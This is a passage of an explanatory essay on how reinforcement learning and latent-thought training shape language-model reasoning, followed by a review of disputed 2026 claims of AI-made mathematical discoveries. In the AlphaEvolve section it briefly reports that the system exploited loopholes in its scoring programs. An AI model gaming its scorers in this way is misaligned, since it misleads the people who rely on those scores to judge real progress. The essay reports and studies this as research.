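The researchers also trained Llama on mathematical web pages selected and prepared to emphasise the same behaviours, and it again improved about as much as Qwen. This suggests that when records contain little searching, a developer can make up for it without writing examples for every task. But the study used one simple game and small models, and the priming examples came from a much stronger model that could already search. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Qwen learned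 these habits from people's writing or from other models' output.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

A reader can often fill in what an author left out. Someone reading "the difference between two consecutive squares is 35, so the larger is 324" might work out that (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, so *n* is 17 and the larger square is 18², or 324. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to make models learn from text in this way.

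"Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts" describes an experiment on a limited set of mathematical web pages, each divided into short passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was then trained on the pages together with these inferred thoughts. It scored 25.4 per cent on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the original pages and 19.4 per cent after training on versions rewritten as step-by-step reasoning.

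Some of this gain may reflect what GPT-4o-mini already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether a small model could improve by inferring thoughts itself, after a small amount of initial help. If *X* is a passage and *Z* is a possible thought behind it, then

$$p(Z\mid X)\propto p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)$$

A thought is a good explanation for a passage if it was plausible beforehand and makes the passage more likely. Suppose a proof begins by dividing some points equally. The writer may have been thinking that symmetrical arrangements are often useful. That thought has a probability of 0.3, and the passage would follow from it with a probability of 0.01. Or the writer may have been thinking that the number of points on each side will never change. That thought has a probability of only 0.05, but the passage would follow from it with a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for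 each thought gives 0.003 and 0.01, so the second thought is more than three times as likely to have led to the passage.

The small model wrote several possible thoughts for each passage, and the method favoured those that explained the passage better. The researchers trained a new model on the results and repeated the process. The models improved over at least three rounds, and sampling more thoughts for each passage helped.

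This is the most direct evidence that a model can recover useful reasoning from text that omits it. But a useful explanation of a passage isn't necessarily what its author was thinking. GPT-4o-mini was told to give the background and derivations behind each claim, and it usually presented them in an orderly way. Such explanations may fill gaps in an argument without including any of the ideas its author tried and rejected.

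### Reasoning outside language

Silver and Sutton's doubts about human language as a medium for thought would apply even to a complete record of what people think. A language model processes each token through a fixed series of layers. A result computed in the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model writes. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. The model can still draw on parts of its earlier internal states when it processes later tokens, but it has to commit to one token at each step.

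In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta removed that restriction by feeding the model's final internal state back in as its next input. They first trained GPT-2 to write its reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with internal ones. On a logic test that required planning, the new method scored 97 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for written reasoning, but used far fewer steps.

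Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) pretrained such a model on ordinary web text. Ruan and colleagues describe how its internal states tend to settle as the layers repeat, and they liken this settling to thinking. The model can learn to use extra computation without anyone supplying written steps.

These experiments suggest that sentences aren't always the most efficient way for a model to reason. But they used much smaller models than the leading ones of 2026, so they can't show which approach would work better at that scale. Written reasoning also has the practical advantage that human records provide an enormous number of examples to start from. Models can move away from human style while still using words. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen began by writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which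 is too high", but later it just tried one calculation after another until it reached the target.

### Whether imitated reasoning is reasoning

Some philosophers and scientists object that a model is only imitating reasoning, however much of the process it reproduces. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) reply that imitating the process can be a way of carrying it out. People have traditionally thought that reasoning requires understanding concepts. Kempt and Lavie argue that for many tasks it doesn't, because reasoning models can write out a line of thought, test it, find mistakes and use what they have written to reach a new conclusion.

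Kempt and Lavie think it is more useful to ask whether a model reasons at a human level than whether it reasons as humans do. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, unlike a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. If a model imitates a person checking a sudoku and finds a repeated number, the number really is repeated.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that people understand the world through theories about cause and effect, while models process data about what has already happened. A person with a theory can expect something that no existing data supports and design an experiment to test it. Kempt and Lavie accept that models' weak connection to the physical world can make their reasoning brittle, but think that models' ability to correct themselves shows more capacity than Felin and Holweg's objection allows.

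Kempt and Lavie also consider a mathematical argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-like intelligence by computation would take impossible amounts of resources, even under idealised conditions. Kempt and Lavie note that the argument doesn't rule out a computational explanation of the human mind. A problem can also be intractable in general but manageable in many of the cases that occur in practice. For example, airlines schedule their crews every day, although no known method can quickly find the best schedule in every possible case.

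Their reply is most convincing when the text contains everything needed to solve the problem. A model that writes out a valid proof has proved the theorem, whether or not it understands the proof. But if someone asks whether a stack of crates will fall, the model can reason faultlessly from the description and still be wrong because the description left out the loose crate at the bottom.

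## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among those already there

Reward training made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far more accurate at mathematics. It may have taught the model to solve problems that were beyond it before, or only made it succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. The higher accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. If reward training can only make existing abilities more reliable, what a model learned from human records will limit what it can discover, however long developers train it.

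### Counting solutions over many attempts

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. They usually measure pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has made the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

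Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem gives a figure that depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. The overall score is the average over all problems.

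The ranking of two models can depend on *k*. For example, a base model might have a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test, while a trained model has a 60 per cent chance on 70 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

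The trained model does better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 60 attempts per problem. Someone who can run 256 attempts and check the answers automatically would therefore solve more problems with the base model.

This crossover depends on the trained model having no chance at all of solving the remaining problems. With even a 0.5 per cent chance per attempt on each of them, it would solve 92 per cent of the test in 256 attempts and nearly all of it in 1,024. Researchers may therefore need a very large number of samples to distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that now uses it very rarely.

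### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues found crossovers like this in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which appeared in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They also tested models trained on programming and on mathematical questions with pictures. Each model had up to 128 attempts at each problem in the easier mathematics tests and up to 1,024 in the harder ones.

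The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the questions than the trained version in 128 attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

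They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
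| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 training steps, the model's accuracy on new problems more than doubled, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, its accuracy rose by another 16 points on the problems it was practising but by only 3 on new ones, and it solved fewer of both in 256 attempts. This loss isn't inevitable, since three of the six training algorithms tested left the model solving very slightly more new problems in 256 attempts than the base model did.

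Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the solutions the base model itself was most likely to write. This suggests that the trained model was using lines of reasoning the base model already had, although the researchers made the comparison on only two problems.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the trained model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning only selects among those it already has. But the teacher must already have these ways of reasoning, so distillation can't explain how the most capable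 model could improve.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities to a system like AlphaGo Zero more easily than to a language model, because a question has vastly more possible answers than Go has possible games. Pretraining gives a language model its first correct answers, but also keeps its attempts close to what it has read. Attempts that stray far from that text are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar methods.

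### Objections to the test

A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes get the right answer by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 guesses about 23 per cent of the time, and in 1,024 guesses about 64 per cent. Models don't guess every number equally often, so their chances may be better or worse.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, looking at school problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six of the hardest AIME problems. Base models also overtook trained ones at programming, where answers are much harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass every test.

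Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) made a stricter version of the measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even when both had many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge can spot bad reasoning, but it strengthens the objection that luck could explain Yue's findings, and a handful of hand checks can't rule that out.

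Yue's training runs were also small. The run in the table above used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and went over the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. When the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each problem during training instead of 8, it could solve slightly more, though still fewer than the base model. They left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

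In a talk at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that the French company Mistral had trained to reason with reinforcement learning alone. They said the same conclusion held, but their slides don't include the scores. They limited their claim to current methods "in the open-source community" and suggested that more varied tasks, better exploration and tool use might allow models to go further.

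It is also unclear whether one success in 256 attempts counts as an ability. With enough attempts, a program that typed at random would eventually write a correct proof of any provable theorem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. Their reply is reasonable for competition problems with an automatic checker. But a model can't practically make 200 attempts if each requires a week-long experiment, or if it must give a patient a single diagnosis.

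### Longer training and combined skills

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites two papers from 2025 as evidence that reward can do more than Yue and colleagues found. In one of them, *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. On some tasks, it also solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

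The gains in *ProRL* were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already fairly strong, the trained model lost its lead as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement reward training would have produced without that help.

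Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to combine skills it already had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model couldn't have read about them. One operation might double every letter and another move the first letter to the end. Applying both in turn to "cat" gives "ccaatt" and then "caattc". The model first learned the separate operations, then earned rewards for carrying out two in a row.

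After this training, the model could apply pairs of operations it had never seen together and handle longer sequences than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. But Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that the model had been through ordinary pretraining. The pretraining data presumably included a great deal of code and mathematics in which one operation follows another, so the model may already have learned a general tendency to combine steps, which reward then strengthened.

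### A small world with known rules

To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data. The data came from an artificial world of 20 letters, with rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. If a rule turns *b* into *dff*, then *dff* can also shrink back to *b*. In pretraining, the model was trained on long chains of single steps in both directions. In the reward stage, it had to shrink a long string to a particular letter. It earned a reward if it finished on that letter, whether or not its steps obeyed the rules.

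The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time, so it had to find shortcuts. For example, if *ae* can shrink to *c*, and *bc* can shrink to *a*, then *bae* can shrink to *a* in one step. The researchers could check whether each shortcut was valid or a cheat.

The test had five levels of difficulty, with 16 problems at each. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5 per cent of the problems at the lowest level, 6.25 per cent at the middle level and none at the top two. After reward training, the model could solve problems at every level in only 16 attempts. It first improved at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds of training it began to use valid shortcuts, and by about 12,500 rounds it was using them more often than single steps.

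Training the model only to imitate its own successful attempts, as STaR did, worked faster at first but then stopped helping. The researchers attribute this to how each method treats a bad shortcut. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the shortcut appears in two of the successes and ten of the failures. If the model imitates only the successes, half of its training examples contain the shortcut. Group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm DeepSeek used, gives each success a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The shortcut's total weight is 2 × 1.73 − 10 × 0.58, or about −2.3, so the model learns to avoid it.

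The model still needed to see shrinking steps follow one another in pretraining before it could learn from reward to combine them. When it had seen few such chains, it never learned to use shortcuts reliably. Adding more shrinking steps made little difference if they were scattered.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, this time training it to simplify logical circuits. Before reward training, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also learned a shortcut that nobody had shown it and no training problem required, which is that "*X* or (*Y* exclusive-or *Y*)" equals *X* because the part in brackets is always false. The model used this shortcut correctly in seven of the nine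 circuits where it applied.

These results are much harder to explain as selection than those on competition problems. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem probably has a success rate below 0.3 per cent, although it may not be zero. But the harder problems were hard because the length of the answer was limited, and the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time if it had been allowed to write more. Training clearly produced a new and shorter method, but the experiment does not show that the pretrained model was incapable of finding the answers without that limit.

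### Helping a model past its hardest problems

A model learns nothing about how to solve a problem if all its attempts fail, so ordinary reward training has little effect on the problems that would extend its abilities. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated a cycle three times. First, they sampled 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. Next, they trained the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. Finally, they used ordinary reward training on problems of suitable difficulty.

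On average, the new method raised the share of test problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The effects of ordinary training varied widely. It raised one Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly above the new method's 33.3, but cut a Llama model's score on a set of 500 competition problems from 73.6 to 55.4.

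The starting models failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The new method made 226 of these solvable. The published totals also imply that the models could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before.

This result is difficult to interpret because distillation from the teacher can introduce new methods without any reward, and Cai and colleagues did not test models trained only on the teacher's solutions. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions, but Gandhi's experiments showed that a small number of examples can change a model's habits enough to make later reward training much more effective.

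The starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the models, a small Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, solved only 16.7 per cent of the 2024 AIME in 256 attempts. DeepSeek had reported about 86 per cent for the same model in a single attempt. Something in the test, such as a tight limit on answer length, probably lowered the models' scores, and part of the gain may have come from learning to work within that limit.

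### Decisions the base model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where reward training makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B's base model on mathematics and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token, and everywhere else the base model continued as usual.

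The models' choices differed on only about 4 per cent of tokens, but using the trained model's choices there raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

| What wrote the solution | Accuracy in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own most probable token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
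| Base model, using the trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at certain fixed points | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and that word accounts for about a third of the gain. It also wrote "Wait" about six times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" by rule did more harm than good. The word helps when there is something to check, and otherwise interrupts reasoning that was going well. In one successful solution, the borrowed "Wait" came just after a total and led the model to check whether it had counted anything twice.

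The "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle amount to roughly 250 tokens, or 4 per cent of a solution of about 6,200 tokens. In the successful solutions that the researchers examined most closely, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The experiment doesn't identify which borrowed tokens mattered. The base model continues from text that includes each borrowed token, so a single change can affect everything that follows. Its solutions were nearly twice as long with the borrowed tokens as without them.

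Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward training simply makes the model favour the solutions that were already most probable. They sampled whole solutions from the base model, strongly favouring the more probable ones. On easier competition problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reward training raised it to 84.4. On the AIME, this sampling gave no consistent improvement. Reward training had therefore changed which choices the model favoured, rather than only strengthening the base model's existing probabilities.

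The mixture of the two models also did well when given 256 attempts at each problem. It solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, while the base model and the trained model each solved about 61 per cent. A larger model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The trained model's choices evidently helped on problems that it could not solve when it wrote the whole solution, probably because the base model's text was more varied. The mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could have been due to chance.

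Zhang and colleagues say that none of this proves that training creates lines of reasoning the base model could never produce. Their method also can't replace training, because it has to run the trained model at every token to find where the two models' predictions differ.

### Likely steps and unlikely solutions

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish individual steps from whole solutions. Training that makes already likely steps slightly more likely can turn a solution the model would almost never find into one it usually finds. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps and, as in LeCun's formula, errors are independent. A base model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises this to 95 per cent, the model will complete it about once in 169. In 256 attempts, the base model has a 0.7 per cent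 chance of finding the proof and the trained model has a 78 per cent chance.

The effect is greater if the base model rarely makes the right choice at some steps. Suppose that a solution has ten points at which the base model makes the right choice only 10 per cent of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts, and never if it always takes its most probable choice. A trained model that makes the right choice 60 per cent of the time at each point will get all ten right about once in 165 attempts. The base model could make each of these choices, but no practical amount of sampling from it would have found the whole solution.

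Real models can recover from some mistakes, so their chances of success don't fall quite as steeply as solutions get longer. Training also needs some successes to start from, which easier problems with the same steps can supply. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam's small world emerged in roughly this way, since the model could solve most of the practice problems without them.

Whether reinforcement learning added an ability depends on how many attempts the base model would have needed to find a solution, and whether anyone could have recognised it. It isn't enough to ask whether the solution was among the model's possible outputs. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so its possible outputs include every proof that fits within its length limit. Similarly, a player who picks legal Go moves at random could play a perfect game, but nobody would say that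 AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random, only selected among abilities it already had.

By that standard, the experiments support both sides under different conditions. Short training on one kind of problem mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and can make it worse at problems it used to solve occasionally. Longer or more carefully arranged training can enable a model to find solutions that it did not find in hundreds of attempts before training, especially when it already knows the separate steps. None of the experiments shows a model learning to do something when it started with none of the component skills.

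Most of these studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion. Apart from the preliminary test of Magistral Medium, there seems to be no comparable published test of the largest models. Outside researchers can't easily run one because it requires both the base model and the trained one, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their leading systems.

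## Whether these systems have found results no human had

Comparing a trained model with its base model shows what training added, but not whether the trained model can do anything that people can't. A more direct test is to give the model a problem nobody has solved. If it succeeds, it has outscored the best person and so met Cunningham's super-strong grade on that question. In 2026, AI companies claimed hundreds of such solutions. A few have survived very thorough checks and a few were wrong, and it is often unclear how much of the work the model did.

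### Judging a claimed discovery

A problem may be unsolved because the best specialists have failed at it for decades, or because nobody has seriously tried it. The research organisation Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath* that this made early AI solutions hard to interpret. It also matters who chose the problem and how. A developer who names one problem in advance and solves it has shown more than one who tries thousands and announces only the successes.

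Somebody then has to check the answer, which is much easier if the proof is written in Lean. But Lean only confirms that the code proves the formal statement at the top of the file. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every even number is the sum of two odd numbers. The people who maintain Lean's mathematical library therefore check that the statement is right, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that independent checking programs accept the proof.

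A correct answer may not be new, because somebody may have published it in an obscure journal or be about to publish it. A person may also have supplied the main idea and left the model to fill in the details. It is hardest to judge whether the method is new, because almost every new method reuses old ones.

### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, produces results that are unusually easy to check. People write a program that scores possible solutions. Language models then rewrite a candidate program, and the system runs each version and keeps the better ones to rewrite again.

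AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7², or 49. DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years.

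Readers soon pointed out that Abraham Waksman had published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970. But his method works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers. Order does matter for matrices, so the method can't be applied recursively to large matrices split into 4 × 4 grids of smaller ones.

| Method | Year | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Can be reused inside larger matrices |
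|---|---|---|---|
| School method | | 64 | Yes |
| Strassen's, used twice | 1969 | 49 | Yes |
| Waksman's | 1970 | 46 | No |
| AlphaEvolve's | 2025 | 48 | Yes |

The new result holds, but it is narrower than many headlines suggested. Within weeks, three mathematicians published a method that also uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. People had chosen the problems and written the scoring programs. When Terence Tao and several colleagues later tested the system on 67 problems, they found that it was also very good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring.

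### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed. The researchers withdrew the claim.

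In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics autonomously.

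Announcements like these don't show how often models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures this with 68 problems chosen from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked interesting, difficult problems whose solutions could be published in a high-level journal if a person found them. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help and for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs tested, solved two problems (3 per cent).

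Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, but people had solved none of them, so on those two it did better than every mathematician who had tried. The set also excludes problems that earlier models had solved, although Epoch AI cites Bloom's estimate that there were only three to five of this calibre. The score does show that a leading model couldn't reliably solve good open problems on a small budget. OpenAI spent far more on its next target.

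### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

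The work went in stages, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working as agents, first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which took them 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for this problem would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. That is at least 20,000 times the spending limit for an Erdős problem in Epoch's test.

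The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally believe the result is correct. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported in October that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying 166-page paper. The paper's explanation is therefore much less certain than the theorem itself. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

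People steered this work less than they steered AlphaEvolve's, but OpenAI started with a useful hint. It began on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Those rumours suggested that a solution was within reach and worth a great deal of computing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next to be solved.

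Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company at first couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but it found no evidence that their private work had trained the model behind the proof.

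A dispute in biology raised the same difficulty that month. Reuters reported that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people already had at least part of the result, and a search of published papers would not have shown this. An outsider can't settle such a case without a record of what information the model was given and when.

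Nobody can yet say whether the Navier–Stokes proof contains a new idea. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper wasn't written for humans and "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Buckmaster and Alpöge published their own 79-page paper on 20 November, claiming a stronger result in which no outside force acts on the fluid. By late November, nobody outside their team appeared to have checked it, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs.

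### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

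OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. At the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unchecked ones to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

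Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model is good at some kinds of problem and very bad at others. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suspected the model had generated them. If so, that would be an interesting ability, but it would also make it easier for the model to select questions it could answer.

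Later that month the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It also said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium problem, but it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The claim is weak evidence until others can read the proof.

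### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how closely a standard formula, li(*x*), estimates π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where the π on the right is the ordinary number 3.14159. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

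This is the clearest case of a problem that people had tried hard to solve. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, volunteers certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it met all four of their conditions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the statement experts had vetted beforehand. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to other checks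 that reached the same result. An error now seems very unlikely. The Clay Institute won't consider awarding the prize until a proof has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

The division of labour between Claude and Alpöge is less clear. In Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wanted to combine two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified setting. He says he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

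His main example is a step that adapts Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a related theorem. Stepanov used functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude had been looking at chains of theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift is a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that to study primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* links, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

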